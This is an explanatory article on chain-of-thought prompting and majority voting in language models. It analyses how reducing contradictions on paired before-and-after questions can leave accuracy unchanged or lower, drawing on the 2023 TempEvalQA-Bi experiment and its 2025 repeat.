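# Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency: why more consistent answers from language models are not always more accurate

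## How a language model answers, and what step-by-step prompting and voting change

A language model is a program that continues text, so it answers a question by writing what comes next. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user also asks for intermediate steps or includes examples of them, so that the model writes out some working before its final answer. Researchers introduced the technique in 2022 to get more correct answers. It can also stop a model from contradicting itself, but the two effects do not always occur together.

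Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, gave two models a news article about a data breach at a restaurant chain. The company had determined which restaurants the thieves had hit, and it had been processing card payments securely since June 11. The researchers asked each model whether the company determined this before the secure processing, and whether it did so after. LLaMA-65B, a model from Meta, answered "yes" to both questions, so one of its answers must be false. GPT-4, from OpenAI, answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. Its answers are consistent with each other, but both are wrong according to the answer key.

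Both models had written out steps before answering. The answer key is debatable here, because the company confirmed the breach only on June 13, two days after the secure processing began, which seems to support GPT-4's answer. This doubt shows how different the two failures are, since a reader can see that LLaMA-65B made a mistake without reading the article, but needs both the article and a trusted answer key to judge GPT-4.

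These are paired questions, meaning that their correct answers must be opposite. A model that answers "yes" to both has one answer right and one wrong. It can remove the contradiction by changing either answer. If it changes the right one, both answers are wrong, which makes the pair consistently wrong. In the 2023 experiment, step-by-step prompts reduced contradictions in every model but lowered the accuracy of some.

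### Tokens, probabilities and decoding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the decoding method, picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The simplest method is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write the rule as

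$$\tilde{y}_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} \log p_\theta(y_t = v \mid c;\ \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

where *c* is the prompt, *V* the vocabulary and ỹ with the subscript *t* the token at position *t*. The process stops when the model produces a token that marks the end. The θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size: LLaMA-65B has 65 billion, and PaLM, a Google model that figures in much of the early work, has 540 billion. For GPT-4 and other commercial models the count is often a secret, as Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, point out.

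The alternative to greedy decoding is sampling, which draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, first sharpens or flattens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose a model is about to give its answer, with a probability of 0.6 on "yes" and 0.4 on "no". Sampling produces "yes" 60% of the time at *T* = 1 and about 69% of the time at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used *T* = 0 for a single attempt at a problem and *T* = 0.7 for a hundred attempts, having found by trial that these values worked best.

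So a greedy answer doesn't show how much more probable it was than the alternatives. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 and a model that assigns it 0.99 both answer "yes", and in principle they do so every time someone repeats the question.

Neither method compares the model's answers to different questions. The model receives "Was A before B?" and "Was A after B?" as separate prompts and produces a separate distribution over answers for each. If "yes" is the most likely answer to both, greedy decoding produces the same contradiction on every run.

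Accuracy on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) is the share of questions on which the model's final answer matches the key. To check for a match, a program first has to find the final answer in the model's text. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a program that took the first number in the text as the answer to an arithmetic question, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. They also tried two prompts that asked for an answer without written steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the same model scored 12.7% with a closing phrase tailored to the answer format and 54.3% with a plain "The answer is". Guessing would get about half right, so the lower score presumably reflects answers that the program could not read more than a lack of ability in the model.

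### Prompts that ask for steps

By 2022, a common way to give a language model a task was few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the new question. A prompt without examples is called zero-shot. Each few-shot example normally contained a question and its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added worked steps between the question and the answer.

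In the paper's illustration, the prompt includes an example question about how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version of the example gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first works out that two cans of three make six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought six more. After the ordinary example, the model answered 27. After the example with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9. The model followed the format of the example, which contained no hint about apples or subtraction.

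Writing out the steps can help because each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next one. By the time it has to add 6, the intermediate result 3 is already in that text. Wei and colleagues found that the steps helped only when they had content and came before the answer. When models instead wrote a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed, accuracy was about the same as with direct answers. The same happened when the reasoning came after the answer.

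With eight such examples, PaLM's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, though only the larger models improved. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains of thought in which LaMDA, another large Google model, gave a wrong answer. A little under half were nearly correct, with only a calculation error or one missing step. The rest were based on a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent.

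Kojima and colleagues then showed that the examples were optional. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then gave it back the question and its own text, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems with several steps, this raised the accuracy of one OpenAI model from 17.7% to 78.7%. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%, an early sign that the benefit depends on the kind of question. Solved examples and the added sentence both count as chain-of-thought prompting, and it is easy to use them together. The prompt for the before-and-after questions, for instance, contained both an instruction to explain step by step and solved examples about a different article.

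A reasoning model does this without the prompt because its developers have trained it, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. In the simplest version of that training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers and receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The training then adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. OpenAI released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Without a request for steps, a model from 2022 would typically answer straight away, but a reasoning model may still write a chain of thought, which makes it harder to find out what the steps contributed.

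The training has greatly improved accuracy. On *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), a deliberately difficult set of reasoning tasks, the best reasoning model scored 44.8% and the best general-purpose model 9.8%. (These are harmonic means over the tasks, so a very low score on any one task lowers them sharply.) Contradictions have been harder to eliminate. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare points on a line and to reason about family trees, and even R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes gave inconsistent answers. Those models are now well over a year old, but the simple reward just described scores each answer separately, so a model earns nothing extra under it for giving compatible answers to two related questions.

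### Voting, and the two meanings of "self-consistency"

Voting leaves the prompt alone and changes the decoding. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled several chains of thought for one question and returned the most frequent final answer. To see why this can differ from greedy decoding, write *q* for the question, *r* for a chain of thought and *a* for an answer. The total probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains that could lead to it:

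$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r)$$

For example, a question might have only three possible chains, each starting with a different token, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first ends in "yes" and the other two in "no". Greedy decoding follows the first chain and returns "yes". But "no" has a total probability of 0.6, so a vote over enough samples will return "no". Whether that is an improvement depends on whether "no" is true, which the model's probabilities alone don't establish.

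Wang and colleagues named their method "self-consistency", and *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) and the textbook-like *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still use the word that way. But it already had another meaning. Chen and colleagues call a system self-consistent if no two of its statements contradict each other, and Qiu and colleagues mean much the same when they require a model to treat "before" and "after" as mutually exclusive. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses the word for something close to this, the stable application of one concept across related prompts. Novikova and colleagues surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of consistency. Their survey uses "self-consistency" in one place for the stability of a model's explanations across similar inputs, and in another for the fit between a model's reasoning and its final answer, where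 it lists Wang and colleagues' paper as an example.

A result about one meaning of consistency is easy to mistake for a result about the other. Voting raised PaLM's accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The experiment did not test whether a model that contradicts itself less is right more often, though "self-consistency improves accuracy" could be read that way, because voting only compares answers to the same question. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 on both a "before" question and its "after" partner, a vote on each will probably return "yes" twice, and adding more samples makes this contradiction more likely.

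From here on, "majority voting" means sampling several chains of thought and returning the most frequent final answer. "Consistency" means agreement among a model's own answers, whether or not they are correct. The surrounding text will specify which answers, such as those to two paired questions or to one question asked repeatedly.

### Four recurring benchmarks

Much of the evidence on prompting and voting comes from the same few sets of questions.

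- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 problems from MATH, a harder collection of competition mathematics; Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, held them back for evaluation when they used the other 4,500 test problems in training.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its makers kept only questions that two experts answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong.
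- BIG-Bench Hard gathers 23 tasks, from working out dates to evaluating logical expressions, on which the best model at the time of selection scored no higher than the average human rater, as *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) recounts.

None of these benchmarks was easy for the models of its day, but at least two are now easy for the strongest models. Kazemi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that top models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, which is why they built a replacement. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out; Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its own scoreboard, *GPQA Diamond*, because the scores have saturated. A model that scores 96.3% misses about seven questions, so even a perfect prompting method could add fewer than four percentage points.

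## How contradictions and accuracy are measured, and how the two are linked

The benchmarks just described score each question separately, so a contradiction between two answers doesn't affect the score. To find contradictions, researchers have to compare at least two answers that should be consistent. They get these answers by asking paired questions, rewording one question, or running the same question repeatedly.

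### What gets compared

Paired questions, like the two about the data breach, have opposite correct answers. Qiu and colleagues built their pairs from an existing set of yes-or-no questions about news articles. They kept the questions containing "before" or "after" and swapped that word to give each question a partner. This method assumes that one event came first, because if both happened at the same moment, the correct answer to both questions would be "no".

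A reformulation asks the same question in different words, so the correct answer normally stays the same. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues had models complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on". A consistent model names the same television channel both times.

The changes can also be logical. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tell a model that the ground is wet if it is raining, and that it is raining, then ask whether the ground is wet. One variant replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining). Another asks whether it is "NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet". The correct answer is "yes" in all three versions. With a single negation, "Is the ground not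 wet?", the correct answer becomes "no", so the original and this variant are paired questions.

Repeat agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when it is asked the identical question repeatedly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that act through software tools. They gave each agent the same task five times, such as a customer's request to change a booking, and recorded whether it succeeded. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, but the outcomes still varied, because hardware rounding and server load can change a model's output.

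A model can be perfectly consistent on one comparison and completely inconsistent on another. For example, a model that answers "yes" to every question contradicts itself on every pair of opposite questions, but its answers are fully consistent across paraphrases and repeated runs.

### Negation, symmetry and transitivity

The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts contradictions by the logical rule they break. Under the negation rule, a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. LLaMA-2 70B broke this rule by answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. The survey mentions symmetry when discussing questions paired with a version that contains an antonym or a negation, such as "before" paired with "after". A related check also swaps the events, so "Was A before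 B?" and "Was B after A?" must get the same answer.

Checking transitivity takes three questions. For example, a question-answering model called Macaw answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but also that a magpie does not have wings.

Error rates for these rules are hard to compare because some rules are much easier to break than others. Two opposite yes-or-no questions allow four combinations of answers, two of them contradictory. The three magpie questions allow eight combinations, and only "yes, yes, no" is contradictory. Answers chosen by coin flip would therefore break the negation rule half the time and the transitivity rule an eighth of the time.

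The survey describes a score for rules such as "iron is metal". A model can break this rule only if it has said that something is iron, so a model that answers "no" to everything never breaks it. Such a model would also look accurate on these datasets, because most of the correct answers are "no". Researchers therefore measure accuracy there with F1, which gives no credit for correctly answering "no". Cheng and colleagues also warn that improving one type of consistency does not necessarily improve the others.

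### The arithmetic of paired questions

For paired yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic links contradictions and accuracy. Suppose the correct answers are "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. The model can answer the pair in four ways.

| Model's answers | Number right | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| yes, no | 2 | both right |
| yes, yes | 1 | inconsistent |
| no, no | 1 | inconsistent |
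| no, yes | 0 | consistently wrong |

Let *A* be the share of pairs with both answers right (the pair accuracy), *I* the share that are inconsistent (the inconsistency rate) and *W* the share that are consistently wrong. Every pair is of exactly one type, so

$$A + I + W = 1$$

Since an inconsistent pair has one right answer out of two, accuracy per question, *q*, is

$$q = A + \frac{I}{2}$$

Replacing *I* with 1 − *A* − *W* gives another form:

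$$q = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{A - W}{2}$$

Accuracy per question depends on how far the pairs with both answers right outnumber the consistently wrong ones, not on the inconsistency rate itself.

A hypothetical model answers 100 pairs with one prompt, then again with a second prompt that makes it more consistent. The table gives two possible results for the second prompt.

| | Both right (*A*) | Inconsistent (*I*) | Consistently wrong (*W*) | Accuracy per question (*q*) |
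|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 40 | 50 | 10 | 65% |
| Second prompt, case 1 | 45 | 20 | 35 | 55% |
| Second prompt, case 2 | 35 | 20 | 45 | 45% |

In case 1, the inconsistency rate falls by 30 points and pair accuracy rises by 5, but accuracy per question falls by 10. Thirty contradictions have disappeared. The number of pairs with both answers right has grown by only five, while the number with both wrong has grown by 25. In general, if the inconsistency rate falls by *D* and a fraction *s* of that fall turns up as extra pairs with both answers right, accuracy per question changes by

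$$\Delta q = \left(s - \frac{1}{2}\right) D$$

Here *s* is 5/30, which gives the loss of 10 points. The model would have to resolve half of the contradictions correctly to break even, because each contradictory pair already had one right answer.

In case 2, pair accuracy falls too, from 40% to 35%. Resolving old contradictions wrongly can't lower pair accuracy by itself, so at least five pairs that the model had answered correctly must have gone wrong under the new prompt. Some correct pairs may also have gone wrong in case 1, since these figures are net changes. A rise of five could mean that the model gained twenty correct pairs and lost fifteen.

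The errors also become harder to notice. With the first prompt, 70 of the 200 answers are wrong, and 50 of those are in contradictory pairs, where a user who asked both questions would see that something was wrong. In case 1, 90 answers are wrong, but only 20 are in contradictory pairs. The share of errors that a contradiction could expose falls from 71% to 22%.

*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (2024) measures consistency separately for right and wrong answers, and treats high consistency as good for right answers and as a fault for wrong ones. Elazar and colleagues had already made a similar split with BERT-large, an early Google model. They found that pairs of wordings produced matching answers 65.2% of the time for facts the model got right with at least one wording, and 48.1% of the time for facts it never got right.

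### Where the arithmetic stops working

A wrong answer key can distort pair accuracy but doesn't change the inconsistency rate. If the key has two events in the wrong order, it is wrong about both questions, so a pair with both answers right is counted as consistently wrong, and a pair with both answers wrong is counted as right. An inconsistent pair is still counted as inconsistent. The same is true of debatable cases like the restaurant data breach.

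The formula for accuracy per question also requires that there be only two possible answers. When there are more, two different answers may both be wrong, as when a model names two incorrect television channels for *Homeland*. Accuracy per question can then lie anywhere between *A* and *A* + *I*/2.

Groups of more than two questions cause a subtler problem. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested models that answer questions about images. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model of the time, answered every question correctly for 44.22% of the images, only some for 32.66% and none for 23.12%. The benchmark labels these outcomes "correct", "inconsistent" and "wrong". But one group of questions asks whether the left segment in a picture is longer than, shorter than or equal to the right one.

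For a group of questions like this, the benchmark's labels are the reverse of what logic would suggest. Suppose the segments are equal. A model that answers "yes" only to "longer" is mistaken but coherent, yet the benchmark counts it as inconsistent because it correctly answers "no" to "shorter". A model that gets all three questions wrong has contradicted itself by answering "yes" to both "longer" and "shorter", but it is counted as consistently wrong.

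### How much one score can reveal about the other

A few simple rules for answering are useful reference points, because none of them involves any knowledge.

| Rule for answering a pair | Both right | Inconsistent | Consistently wrong | Accuracy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A separate coin flip for each question | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One coin flip, then the opposite answer | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

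All three rules are right half the time (on average, for the coin flips), but their inconsistency rates range from 0 to 100%. An inconsistency rate well above 50% is higher than random guessing would produce, and usually indicates a preference for one answer. Guan and colleagues found such a preference in LLaVA-1.5, another image model, which answered "yes" 27 percentage points more often than "yes" was correct.

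When no pairs are inconsistent, *q* equals *A*, which can be anything from 0 to 100%. A model that never contradicts itself may therefore be wrong every time, so for paired questions, Cheng and colleagues go too far when they write that logically consistent models can be checked for correctness directly, without complicated benchmarks. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) instead warns against trusting high consistency when accuracy is very low. Consistency and accuracy can also differ in people. The paper's human volunteers were highly consistent, but the models were more accurate on several of the tasks.

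Accuracy does limit inconsistency, however. Each inconsistent pair contains one wrong answer, so the inconsistency rate can be at most twice the error rate:

$$I \le 2(1 - q)$$

A model that is right 95% of the time can contradict itself on no more than 10% of pairs, so very accurate models must be fairly consistent. If a comparison of many models finds that the accurate ones are also the consistent ones, this limit explains some of the correlation. The correlation is weak evidence that making a given model more consistent would make it more accurate.

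Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, worked out a similar limit for reformulations. They define paraphrastic consistency, *P* with the subscript *C*, as the probability that a model's answers to two phrasings of one problem are both right or both wrong. For yes-or-no questions this corresponds to *A* + *W*, or 1 − *I*. If θ is the share of a problem's phrasings that the model gets right, then

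$$P_C = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\right]$$

where the 𝔼 stands for the average over all problems. They compare three imaginary models, each with an accuracy of 80%. One gets every phrasing right for 80% of the problems and every phrasing wrong for the rest, so its consistency is 1. Another gets 80% of the phrasings right for each problem, and the formula gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, the lowest value possible at that accuracy. (The third falls in between.) A normal benchmark, with one phrasing per problem, could not tell these models apart, although the first has trouble with certain problems and the second with certain wordings.

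Real models differ in this way too. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave models multiple-choice medical questions and shuffled the order of the options. Two of Meta's older models, Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct, chose the right option about 35% of the time. But shuffling changed Llama2-13B-Chat's answer on 60.5% of the questions and Llama3-8B-Instruct's on only 31.0%. Since the two were about equally accurate, many more of Llama3-8B-Instruct's errors must have been stable. Ganesh and colleagues argue that stable and unstable errors need different remedies. Uncertainty estimates can help catch unstable errors, while stable ones need outside fact-checking or better training data.

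### Scores that ignore correctness and scores that require it

"Consistency" refers to two kinds of score. One measures only whether the answers agree, and the other also requires every answer to be correct.

Elazar and colleagues report two measures alongside ordinary accuracy. "Consistency" is the share of pairs of wordings for the same fact that produce the same answer, and "Consistent-Acc" is the share of facts that the model gets right with every wording. For comparison, they include a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of fact.

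| | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent-Acc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |

The baseline scores almost 39 points higher than BERT-large when correctness isn't counted, but about 6 points lower when answers must be correct. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which uses a version of the same test, also reports the three scores separately.

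Measures of consistency across repeated runs also differ in whether they require success. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent on each task by (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1. Under pass^k, an agent gets credit only if it succeeds in all *k* runs.

Gu and Chen's main score, "family consistency", counts a question and its four reformulations as consistent only if all five answers match the key. For pairs, the equivalent score is *A*, whereas a score that ignores correctness is 1 − *I*. In case 2 of the invented example, 1 − *I* rises from 50% to 80% while *A* falls from 40% to 35%. Two researchers using different scores could therefore report a large gain in consistency and a loss from the same answers.

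A consistency score that requires correct answers is the same as joint accuracy, so it cannot rise while joint accuracy falls. Accuracy on the original questions alone can still fall while family consistency rises. Such a score therefore cannot test whether a model can become more consistent and less accurate on the same groups of questions, and comparing it with scores that do not require correctness is a mistake. The distinction matters less for very accurate models. If a model gets 99% of the original questions right, at most 1% of the families can be wrong throughout, and nearly every family that fails must contain a contradiction.

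It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of score a paper reports. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a group of questions inconsistent when at least one answer in it is wrong. For pairs, that would be *I* + *W*. They add that the before-and-after test of Qiu and colleagues provides this metric directly, but in that test "inconsistent" means giving the same answer to both questions, which is *I* alone. The choice makes a big difference in case 1 of the invented example, where *I* falls from 50% to 20% but *I* + *W* falls only from 60% to 55%.

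One of their results suggests that they counted *I* rather than *I* + *W*. On TRACIE, a set of before-and-after statements about short stories, Llama-3-70B reached an accuracy of 86.5% and an inconsistency of 12.0% with their prompting method. Since 13.5% of its answers were wrong and each pair has two answers, at least 13.5% of the pairs must have contained a wrong answer, so 12.0% is too low to be *I* + *W*. This isn't conclusive, because they tested that model on a random sample of the questions, which may have left some pairs incomplete.

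"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Qiu and colleagues report *A*, counting an answer as correct only if the model gets both questions of the pair right. Kim and Hwang use the same test, but for one model they report an accuracy of 65.4% and an inconsistency of 57.6%. These add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if their accuracy were *A*, so it must be *q*. In the invented example, the answers to the first prompt would have an *A* of 40% and a *q* of 65%.

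## The 2023 experiment on before-and-after questions and its later repeats

Qiu and colleagues investigated whether language models, which learn from text alone, have a coherent understanding of when events happen. They tested the models' common sense about time (for example, whether someone is more likely to have been in love for years or for ten seconds), how well they could put the events of a short story in chronological order, and whether they could answer before-and-after questions without contradicting themselves. The before-and-after test, TempEvalQA-Bi, showed that models can contradict themselves less often without giving more correct answers.

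### How the test works

The questions come from a 2015 competition for programs that extract timelines from text. Its test set had 294 questions about 30 texts, ten each from news, Wikipedia and blogs, according to *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016). The correct answer to the vast majority was "yes", as *Temporal Information Extraction for Question Answering Using Syntactic Dependencies* (2017) notes, so a model could have scored well by always answering "yes".

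Qiu and colleagues paired each before-and-after question with its opposite, which gave them 224 pairs. They gave credit only when a model answered both questions in a pair correctly, so a model that always answers "yes" would now score zero.

They tested GPT-4, three older OpenAI models, and several sizes of LLaMA and LLaMA 2, including "chat" versions with extra training for conversation. For the OpenAI models, they used greedy decoding and converted the output to "yes" or "no". For the LLaMA models, they took whichever of "yes" and "no" was more probable as the next word, which always yields an answer, and averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt.

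The table shows some results for direct answers when the prompt included solved examples. The paper reports the first two columns, and the other two follow from the arithmetic of paired questions.

| Model | Both right | Inconsistent | Consistently wrong | Accuracy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.41% | 27.23% | 5.36% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 46.42% | 48.96% | 4.62% | 70.9% |
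| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 33.93% | 62.05% | 4.02% | 65.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 31.99% | 60.42% | 7.59% | 62.2% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 29.76% | 65.77% | 4.47% | 62.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.27% | 94.94% | 1.79% | 50.7% |

With solved examples, GPT-4 got both answers right in 151 pairs, was inconsistent in 61 and was consistently wrong in 12. Without them it did slightly worse, with both answers right in 64.29% of pairs and inconsistent answers in 31.25%.

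No model was consistently wrong on more than 10% of pairs, so most failures were contradictions. Qiu and colleagues therefore call inconsistency the main cause of the low scores. But the low share of consistently wrong pairs does not show that the models knew the answers. A model that gives the same answer to every question is never consistently wrong, and LLaMA-7B came close to doing that. Any prompt that stops this repetition will produce more pairs with opposite answers, and in some of those pairs both answers will be wrong.

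The researchers suspected that training gives models too little information about time. In a set of training articles from the same competition, only 1,866 of 3,333 event pairs (56%) appeared in the text in chronological order. In one large collection of tasks for training models to follow instructions, only two of the 756 tasks were about time. This could explain why a model gets the order of events wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model answers "yes" to both questions, because a model can avoid that without knowing anything about the events.

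### What step-by-step prompts changed

For the chain-of-thought test, the prompt contained an article about the Hungarian astronaut Bertalan Farkas and three solved questions about it. One was whether Farkas went into space before the American astronaut Jon McBride. The worked answer gave the dates of their flights, May 1980 and October 1984, stated which came first and ended with "yes". The model then received a new article and question.

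With this prompt, the inconsistency rate fell in every model Qiu and colleagues tested. But pair accuracy also fell in LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-70B and LLaMA-2-chat-70B, and rose only slightly in GPT-4. The researchers inferred that "current training and inference paradigms may struggle" with complex questions about time that require self-consistency.

Because the three shares of pairs add up to 100%, the consistently wrong share in these three LLaMA models must have risen by as much as the other two fell combined. Suppose reasoning steps lowered LLaMA-2-chat-70B's inconsistency rate by 10 points and its pair accuracy by 3. Its consistently wrong share would rise from 4.6% to 17.6%, and its accuracy per question would fall by 8 points.

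Under the break-even rule for paired questions, accuracy per question may have fallen even in models whose pair accuracy rose. Counting single questions instead of pairs could therefore add models to the list of three, but could not remove any.

Writing out reasoning steps did not always remove a contradiction. According to one article, the Great Depression began after stock prices started to fall in September 1929. Asked whether the depression started before the mid-1940s, LLaMA-65B gave the 1929 date and stated that the mid-1940s came later, but then answered "no". It also answered "no" when asked whether the depression started after the mid-1940s. GPT-4 got both questions right.

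### How strong the 2023 evidence is

The step-by-step results appear only in a bar chart, without numbers, so the size of each fall is uncertain. The test is also small, with 224 pairs, which gives GPT-4's pair accuracy a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs come from at most 30 texts and GPT-4 may get several pairs about one text wrong for the same reason.

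Comparing two prompts on the same pairs can be more precise, but the precision depends on how many pairs change. If chain-of-thought prompting fixed 15 of GPT-4's contradictions and created 10 new ones, the inconsistency rate would fall by 2.2 points, but chance alone would produce a net change at least that large about 40% of the time. The paper later states that chain-of-thought prompting does not increase GPT-4's self-consistency at all. This fits with a "marginal" improvement only if that improvement was too small to matter, and it is safest to read the GPT-4 result as no clear change.

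The scoring of the LLaMA models is a bigger problem. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" straight after the question leaves no room for steps, so the model's step-by-step answers had to come from generated text. The paper does not specify whether the direct answers in the chart came from generated text too. An appendix gives direct-answer results under both methods, and with one of the three prompts the difference was large:

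| Model | Pair accuracy from probabilities | Pair accuracy from generated text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-chat-70B | 47.32% | 37.05% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 26.78% | 14.29% |

These are two of the three models whose accuracy fell with steps. If the chart compares probabilities with generated text, a change of scoring could account for some or all of the fall. (With the other two prompts, the methods gave LLaMA-2-chat-70B nearly the same score.)

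Generated text can also lack a readable answer. The appendix suggests that the researchers counted such pairs as wrong but left them out of the inconsistency rate. In one case, that rate is 44.44%, which matches four out of nine but no whole number of pairs out of 224. If they treated the step-by-step answers the same way, the three shares need not add up to 100%, and some of the pairs that seem consistently wrong may have been unreadable.

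The experiment is good evidence that contradictions and errors can change separately, but weak evidence of how much accuracy the three LLaMA models lost because of the steps themselves.

### The 2025 repeat

Kim and Hwang tested the same 224 pairs on the newer models Llama-3 (with 8 and 70 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They also tested the models on TRACIE, where the model often has to infer an event that the story never mentions, and on McTACO, the common-sense questions about time that Qiu and colleagues had also used.

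Besides direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting, they tried majority voting over 40 samples. In "reflection", the model reviewed its answer and revised it. In "debate", three copies of the model exchanged answers over two rounds. They compared all of these with a method of their own, counterfactual-consistency prompting. These are the results for GPT-4o, with accuracy per question followed by inconsistency:

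| Method | TempEvalQA-Bi | TRACIE | McTACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.4% / 20.1% | 80.1% / 27.0% | 79.7% / 60.5% |
| Chain of thought | 90.4% / 17.4% | 80.2% / 32.4% | 84.4% / 49.7% |
| Majority voting | 91.7% / 14.7% | 80.1% / 31.4% | 82.9% / 49.7% |
| Reflection | 93.1% / 11.2% | 82.7% / 26.6% | 80.0% / 55.4% |
| Debate | 90.8% / 11.2% | 80.6% / 32.8% | 81.4% / 52.2% |
| Counterfactual-consistency | 93.8% / 8.0% | 85.8% / 17.6% | 90.4% / 35.0% |

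Kim and Hwang's stated definition of inconsistency covers any group with a wrong answer, but GPT-4o's scores are further evidence that they counted only contradictions in the paired questions. If each inconsistent pair has exactly one wrong answer, all other wrong answers come in twos, so the number of wrong answers minus the number of inconsistent pairs must be even. It is even for all six methods on both TempEvalQA-Bi and TRACIE. (The TRACIE sample of 1,000 questions also seems to have consisted of 500 complete pairs, since every inconsistency score is a multiple of 0.2%.)

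A McTACO question can have up to 19 candidate answers, several of which may be correct, and the model accepts or rejects each one separately. A single mistake makes the whole group inconsistent, whether or not the model's answers contradict each other. This is why the McTACO inconsistency scores are so high, and why they are not comparable with those in the other two columns.

For the paired questions, the scores can be turned back into numbers of pairs, listed here as both right, inconsistent and consistently wrong:

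| Method | TempEvalQA-Bi (224 pairs) | TRACIE (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 171 / 45 / 8 | 333 / 135 / 32 |
| Chain of thought | 183 / 39 / 2 | 320 / 162 / 18 |
| Majority voting | 189 / 33 / 2 | 322 / 157 / 21 |
| Reflection | 196 / 25 / 3 | 347 / 133 / 20 |
| Debate | 191 / 25 / 8 | 321 / 164 / 15 |
| Counterfactual-consistency | 201 / 18 / 5 | 385 / 88 / 27 |

On TempEvalQA-Bi, chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4o more accurate and less contradictory, and the number of question pairs it answered consistently but wrongly fell from eight to two. The other three models also improved on both measures. For example, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 65.4% to 69.6%, and its inconsistency fell from 57.6% to 50.0%. No model lost accuracy. Qiu and colleagues had seen losses in three LLaMA models, but the new test included none of those models.

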